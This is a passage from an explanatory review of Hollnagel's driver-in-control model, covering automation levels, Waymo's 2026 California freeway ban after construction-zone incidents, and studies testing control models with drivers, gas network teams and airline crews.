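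The levels depend on what J3016 calls the "dynamic driving task", which covers steering, accelerating and braking, watching the surroundings and responding to them, planning manoeuvres, and signalling to other road users. It excludes strategic functions such as scheduling the trip and choosing destinations and waypoints. The task therefore includes tracking and regulating but not targeting. It also includes some monitoring, such as watching for hazards, but not checking the arrival time against the plan.

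J3016 would therefore exclude the daughter's phone call from the driving task, even though it led her father to drive closer to the lorry ahead. This exclusion is reasonable, because the standard has to set out what the car does and what the person does, and a manufacturer can't answer for why someone is in a hurry. But an engineer who took its definition as a complete account of driving would miss why the father was following so closely.

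The layers also clarify the step from Level 2 to Level 3. Two cars can do the same tracking and regulating and still be on different levels, because in one of them the driver has to monitor the road. The two cars may feel identical to the driver. Novakazi cites a 2018 survey by Seppelt and colleagues in which drivers could tell assistance from full automation but had difficulty with the levels in between. She also reports criticism that the SAE levels are technology-centred, which resembles Hollnagel's complaint about design.

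### The joint system when nobody drives

In 2006 Hollnagel wrote that one reason for having a driver is that vehicles do not carry anyone from one place to another by themselves. A Waymo taxi does so without a human driver, so the driver's half of the joint driver-vehicle system appears to be missing. His slides offer a way to redraw the system's boundary. Any person or object must be included if it matters for keeping control and the system can effectively control it. If something matters but the system can't control it, designers should look for indirect control.

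By this test, the system includes the taxi's software and sensors, and the remote support staff who can help when a car runs into problems. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that this is "not autonomous driving", because so many people work behind the scenes. The system also includes the passenger for targeting, because they chose the destination, and the company, because it changes the software and decides where the cars may go. Road workers and police officers matter for control, but Waymo cannot direct them. It can only try to recognise what they are doing or get information about closures in advance.

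Waymo's driverless system failed at road works in November 2026. The Associated Press reported in *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) that three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on U.S. Route 101 near Burlingame on 5 November. The next day, another tried to get past California Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic in San Francisco. On 11 November the state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from all California freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard". Waymo said that the construction-zone incidents involved no injuries or collisions. It also paused driverless freeway rides in its other markets.

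The Next Web's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones* (2026) reports that the company had already recalled nearly 4,000 cars in June, after 13 similar incidents in Phoenix and the Bay Area. The cars had driven past closure signs, cones and flashing lights. Waymo told the federal regulator that in some cases the software had failed to recognise the construction zone, had prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. In KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026), a spokesperson for the department pointed out that the November incidents came after earlier restrictions and corrective actions.

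Neither the department nor the company analysed the case with the driver-in-control model, so this reading is the author's own. Nothing in the reports suggests a failure of tracking, since the cars kept moving under control and hit nothing. Failing to recognise a closure is a failure of monitoring. Putting other hazards first is harder to classify, because it involves both what the car detected and how it chose its path. The car that tried to pass the patrol cars may have regulated competently, if it treated them as slow traffic. Its mistake would then be failing to recognise that they were slowing everyone down on purpose.

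A monitoring failure is especially serious in a driverless car because the safeguards may depend on monitoring too. A Level 4 car should bring itself to a safe stop when it can't continue, and remote staff can step in when it has a problem. But if the car hasn't detected the closure, the closure can't trigger a stop or a request for help. In an assisted car, a driver who is watching the road might see the cones.

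If the joint system includes the company, it also has a much slower loop, in which Waymo learns of an incident, corrects the software and returns the cars to the freeway. The cars came back gradually from late July and were in a closure again by November, so that loop had not restored control either. The department, acting from outside the joint system, then barred the cars from the freeways, which limited targeting by restricting where they could go.

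Over more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, Waymo reports 82% fewer injury crashes than for comparable human drivers, and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse. Reimer cautions that the software keeps changing, so the cars that drove many of those miles may differ from those on the road now. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, also found that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers. Its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) notes that companies and human drivers report crashes under different rules, so researchers must make laborious adjustments before comparing the two.

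The crash figures are compatible with the freeway ban. Waymo only began offering passengers freeway trips in California in November 2025, so most of the miles probably come from city streets. More importantly, a crash rate is the kind of overall evaluation that Hollnagel and colleagues wanted to supplement. It measures only how often cars crash, so a car that drives through a construction site without hitting anyone just adds crash-free miles to the total.

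## How the model has been applied, tested and criticised

Engineers need a measure of lost control that doesn't depend on crashes if they are to detect problems in a car that drives through a construction site without hitting anything. The Saab project tried to provide one. As Hollnagel and colleagues describe it, the team used the model to define what a joint driver-vehicle system has to achieve. They combined this with a classification, taken from established methods of risk analysis, of the ways in which performance can deviate. This gave them observable signs of lost control, which they graded as mild, serious or severe and tied to particular measurements and types of failure.

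The grade a drive receives depends on the standard used. The father who closed up behind the lorry would pass if he were graded on deviation from his own target, but he would have committed a fault, perhaps a serious one, under a fixed standard of two seconds. Hollnagel and colleagues don't list the signs or report any data from them, so it is unclear which kind of standard they chose, or whether two observers would grade the same drive alike.

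### Inferring what the driver intends

In *Characterizing Driver Intention via Hierarchical Perception–Action Modeling*, Windridge, Shaukat and Hollnagel (2013) tried to build the layers into software that would infer a driver's intentions, so that an assistance system could respond to them. An instrumented car recorded how one driver operated the controls and signals, and they related these records to where the driver was looking.

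The researchers took the layers from ECOM, the general form of the four-loop model, and their descriptions of the intentions on each layer from the Highway Code, the British rules of the road. In their approach, an intention is a change that the driver wants to perceive. A driver who intends to turn left sees a junction ahead and wants to see the side road ahead instead. Large intentions contain smaller ones. For example, driving to work includes staying in the centre of the lane (Windridge, 2017, *Emergent Intentionality in Perception-Action Subsumption Hierarchies*).

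It is difficult to connect a rule such as "give way at this sign" with raw data on pedals and eye movements. Windridge, Shaukat and Hollnagel compared several logic-based methods for doing so. Some were deductive and worked out the driver's intention from the rules, while others were stochastic and used probabilities. A deductive method classified intentions best, which the researchers attributed to how strongly rules govern driving.

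A method that reasons from the Highway Code should do well with a driver who obeys it, but it may do worse when a driver is about to break the Code, which is when an assistance system is most useful. The study also had only one driver, so it can't show how well the method would work for anyone else. Windridge later wrote that the project's demonstrator could work out a driver's hierarchy of intentions from gaze and a road camera, and assist accordingly. Engineers can therefore turn the model's layers into working software, but the demonstrator doesn't show that the assistance prevents crashes.

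### Carsten's objection and Situational Control

Ljung Aust reports that Carsten, besides finding that descriptive models predict little, made a more specific criticism of control models, the group that includes the driver-in-control model. Carsten's criticism was that they describe how the control processes in driving interact, but not how drivers choose the goals of those processes. Software that recognises a driver's intention doesn't explain why the driver formed it either.

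The objection is correct, but the alternatives had not done much better. Motivational models explain driving by the risk or difficulty that drivers will accept. In theory they are easier to test than descriptive models, but Carsten found that nobody had really tested them. Ljung Aust also cites a 2004 review by the road safety researcher Rune Elvik, who found that researchers evaluating road safety measures had not applied any of the existing theories of driver behaviour.

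Ljung Aust adds that both kinds of model generally leave out what drivers expect. He cites a review of 39 studies in which drivers took 0.6 to 0.75 seconds to brake for an event they expected, and 1.5 seconds or more for a complete surprise. At 90 km/h, a car travels at least 19 metres further in the extra time. This criticism is less fair to the driver-in-control model, because it includes feedforward control, in which drivers act on what they expect. But the model gives no braking times, so an engineer couldn't use it to calculate that distance.

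In *A conceptual framework for requirement specification and evaluation of active safety functions*, Ljung Aust and Engström (2011) responded with a framework called Situational Control. Engström had worked with Hollnagel on the 2007 framework for driver support functions, and the new one kept the view of driving as a control process. It added that drivers are motivated to avoid discomfort. This idea comes from the Finnish psychologist Heikki Summala, whose concept of discomfort includes both a feeling of threat and the effort of coping with a demanding situation.

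The framework places the driver, the car and the surroundings in a space of measurable quantities, such as the time gap to the car ahead and how much the driver watches the road. This space has two boundaries. Beyond the comfort zone boundary, the driver begins to feel uneasy, and beyond the safety zone boundary, the driver loses control. A driver can approach the second boundary by following more closely, looking away, or doing a little of both. An engineer can then specify in numbers what a function should do, for example that a collision warning should bring the driver's eyes back to the road while the gap is still above a certain value.

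This addresses the criticism about prediction better than the one about goals. Ljung Aust found that safety margins seem to vary from person to person, so an engineer has to know the limit of a particular driver's comfort before predicting what that driver will do. If the only evidence for that limit is the gap the driver chooses, using the limit to explain the gap is circular. Ljung Aust judged that the framework met his criteria for describing driving and generating hypotheses, but that later use would have to show whether others found it clear enough to work with.

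### Collision warnings in the simulator and on the road

Ljung Aust's experiments show how hard it is to measure the effect of a single function. In a driving simulator, he and his colleagues repeatedly made the car ahead brake hard, with and without a forward collision warning. The warning had no effect the first time, but a strong effect when the event was repeated. The researchers concluded that drivers had switched from closed-loop control, in which they reacted to the situation, to an open-loop strategy, in which they responded directly to the warning.

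The distinction between feedback and feedforward explained a result that an average over all the trials would have hidden. It also affects Hollnagel's proposal to assess each function on the layer it serves, because a tracking test that repeats the same emergency may mostly measure what drivers have learned during the test.

The field data came from the Swedish part of euroFOT, a European trial of driver assistance on public roads. It put 102 cars with both adaptive cruise control and collision warning on the road for about a year each. Ljung Aust compared three months of baseline driving with three months in which the functions were available, and counted critical events in which the car ahead braked. The result for the two functions together depended on the comparison:

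| Functions active | Compared with | Critical events per kilometre |
|---|---|---|
| Collision warning only | Baseline driving without cruise control | 23% fewer |
| Collision warning and adaptive cruise control | Baseline driving with ordinary cruise control | 52% fewer |
| Collision warning and adaptive cruise control | All baseline driving | More |

The last two rows can both be true only if critical events were more than twice as frequent under ordinary cruise control as in baseline driving overall. Drivers used cruise control in different circumstances than when they drove manually, so the comparison with all baseline driving mixes the effect of the function with the effect of where and when people used it. Ljung Aust preferred to keep automated and manual driving separate. None of the critical events ended in a crash, however, and he questioned whether such data can predict crashes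 at all.

He also found that the collision warning changed how people drove even when it was silent. Drivers seemed to learn from it to keep a better distance, so they got into fewer conflicts. An earlier simulator study he cites had a similar result across two functions. Drivers who had already received lane-departure warnings responded well to their first collision warning, while drivers without that experience responded only partially.

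These findings support Hollnagel's advice to look for effects beyond the layer a function serves. A collision warning is meant for emergencies, but here it apparently changed the gap drivers chose, which is part of regulating. The findings also make it risky to calculate the combined benefit of several functions from their separate benefits. If one function prevents 20% of crashes and another prevents 30%, treating them as independent gives a combined reduction of 1 − 0.8 × 0.7, or 44%. Ljung Aust tried several such models on the field data, and none fitted well. In the driver-in-control model, both functions act through the same driver, which gives a reason for the poor fit but not a better formula.

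### Control modes in a simulated gas network

Researchers have tested Hollnagel's models more directly outside driving. Stanton and colleagues tested COCOM, the earlier model, which has four control modes. They had 24 teams of four people, three-quarters of them students, balance supply and demand in a simulated gas network. Each person ran one of four areas. Half the teams sat together, and half worked in separate rooms connected by video and telephone. Half of all the teams used a display with pictures of valves and gas holders, while the others saw a hexagon that changed shape as the network moved out of balance.

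After an hour's training, each team worked for about an hour. One researcher watched the recordings and assigned a control mode to every minute. The teams changed mode 280 times:

| Pair of modes | Changes to the lower mode | Changes to the higher mode |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic and tactical | 17 | 5 |
| Tactical and opportunistic | 87 | 77 |
| Opportunistic and scrambled | 44 | 45 |
| Strategic and opportunistic | 2 | 0 |
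| Tactical and scrambled | 3 | 0 |
| Strategic and scrambled | 0 | 0 |

Hollnagel had predicted that changes would be between neighbouring modes, and all but five were. Three of the five exceptions were from tactical to scrambled, which his theory also allows.

Still, this was not a very demanding test. If the modes are regions on a continuum, anything that changes gradually will mostly move between neighbouring modes. The coder also knew the order of the modes. A second researcher coded three of the 24 recordings, and the two sets of codes had a rank correlation of 0.79. That is high, but rank correlation measures whether two people put the minutes in a similar order, so a coder who rated every minute one mode higher than the other did would still get a perfect score.

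Teams in the same room spent more time in tactical control than separated teams with the hexagon display, and less time in scrambled control than separated teams with the pictures. Classifying control by mode therefore revealed an effect of working conditions, but Stanton and colleagues assumed that tactical control was better and did not show that it led to a better-run network.

For cars, the study can show at most that observers can recognise the modes in people who control a changing process. It didn't test the four loops. Coding behaviour by the minute is also too coarse for driving, because the driver who brakes four seconds late would lose control and crash within one coded minute.

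### Airline crews and unexpected events

Woltjer and colleagues came closer to testing the loops when they applied ECOM and the control modes to airline crews in a research flight simulator. In the first experiment, 12 crews flying a Boeing 747 had to abandon their landing when the wind shifted. The autopilot then stopped following the heading they had set, and a bird strike knocked out one engine and damaged two others.

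The researchers compared their own analysis with scores from three industry experts, who counted how many of the expected actions each crew had carried out. They examined nine crews in detail on two activities, managing the engines after the bird strike and flying the second approach. Five of the crews illustrate the results:

| Crew | Engine management: mode | Expert score | Second approach: mode | Expert score |
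|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Tactical to strategic | 71% | Strategic to tactical | 75% |
| 8 | Opportunistic | 57% | Tactical, partly opportunistic | 50% |
| 10 | Strategic, partly tactical | 57% | Strategic, then tactical | 75% |
| 11 | Opportunistic | 29% | Tactical, then strategic | 75% |
| 12 | Opportunistic, then scrambled | 14% | Scrambled, partly opportunistic | 13% |

Crew 6 evaluated the engines, acted, evaluated again, acted again and then summarised their situation. Crew 12 acted immediately with little evaluation, then turned early towards the runway, which left them too little time. Crew 11 handled the engines in an uncoordinated way but recovered on the approach by giving themselves more time and planning further ahead. Crew 5 talked at length about the engines without deciding anything, and scored 29%.

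Crews in higher control modes generally scored higher, with some exceptions. Crews 8 and 10 earned the same score for engine management, though one was in opportunistic control and the other mostly in strategic control. The scores are also coarse, because the experts looked for only seven actions in engine management. A single action separates crew 6 from crew 10.

Woltjer and colleagues did no statistical test, because they did not regard the modes and the scores as comparable interval scales. A rank correlation, which needs only the order of the values, can be calculated from their tables for the nine crews. It is about 0.7 for engine management and 0.9 for the second approach, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Both figures probably exaggerate the relationship, since the researchers chose five crews with scores near the bottom and four near the top. The two assessments also overlap. Analysts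 judged the control mode partly by how thoroughly a crew evaluated the situation, and the experts gave credit for reviewing the aircraft's status and assessing the runway, so a crew that talked through its options would do well on both.

In the second experiment, ten crews took off from Amsterdam in an Airbus A330. An engine overheated, lightning disrupted the thrust controls, and bad weather closed in on the airport, so the crews had to choose where to land. In the five minutes after they decided to abandon the flight, planning made up 76% of the activities of crews who later landed in Brussels, compared with 52% for crews who returned to Amsterdam. The Amsterdam crews went on to do far more planning in total, but much of it concerned the next few minutes. Several crews discussed where to land only when they were already close to Amsterdam and its bad weather.

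The experts' scores for anticipation also favoured the Brussels crews, who had the four highest scores. Part of that lead came from the scoring itself, because one of the six items on the experts' list gave a point for not landing at Amsterdam. Without that item, one Brussels crew and one Amsterdam crew are level on three points, although the other Brussels crews remain ahead.

Woltjer and colleagues first used the original layers and found that the two groups divided their activities differently between planning and acting. They then separated long-term from short-term planning, but graphs of the two new categories showed no clear pattern, and they found the crews' strategies only through a closer reading. This is a reasonable way to explore complicated material, but a pattern found by adjusting the categories needs to be tested on new crews.

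Drivers are harder to study in this way. Two pilots have to tell each other what they are planning, so an analyst can hear evidence of the upper layers. A driver alone in a car usually says nothing, so the analyst must ask the driver to think aloud or use indirect evidence such as eye movements. The aviation study makes it plausible that broken links between layers matter for drivers too, but it doesn't provide a ready method for finding them in a car.

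### From control loops to functional resonance

Hollnagel himself did not continue this line of testing. After his books with Woods in 2005 and 2006, he turned to resilience engineering and developed the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), which he set out in a 2012 book. An analyst using FRAM maps the functions an activity requires and how they depend on one another, then examines how ordinary variations in them can combine. For example, a driver overtaking a lorry may slightly overestimate the gap in oncoming traffic, the lorry may speed up a little, and the oncoming car may be going a little faster than usual. None of these would matter much alone, but together they can leave too little room.

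FRAM has no fixed set of layers, and its functions can belong to several road users. It therefore suits overtaking, where the outcome depends on what three or four vehicles do. The driver-in-control model represents the other vehicles mainly as conditions that the joint system has to monitor.

The change of method wasn't a retraction. Woltjer and colleagues note that Hollnagel called another of his methods, one for analysing human reliability, "obsolete", but in the same year described cognitive systems engineering as "still very much relevant".

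Grabbe (2024) applied the newer approach to automated cars in *The Contribution of Automated Driving to Road Traffic Safety*, a dissertation he submitted to the Technical University of Munich in 2023. He used FRAM to compare how human and automated driving vary during overtaking. He looked for patterns that avoid accidents as well as those that lead to them, because a record of failures alone does not show how drivers normally adapt to one another. He also quantified how much the functions vary and how strongly the variations reinforce each other, and examined how reliable and valid the model was.

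Grabbe concluded that resilience engineering is an essential missing part of assessing automated driving, mainly because it covers interactions between road users. He considered FRAM promising but described his work as a small-scale foundation, and did not settle how industry could use the method on a large scale. Hollnagel, who invented FRAM, was one of the dissertation's examiners, so the dissertation is not a fully independent assessment of it. Grabbe did not test the driver-in-control model's four loops, but his study suggests that engineers who assess automated cars need to analyse the surrounding traffic in more detail than the model does.
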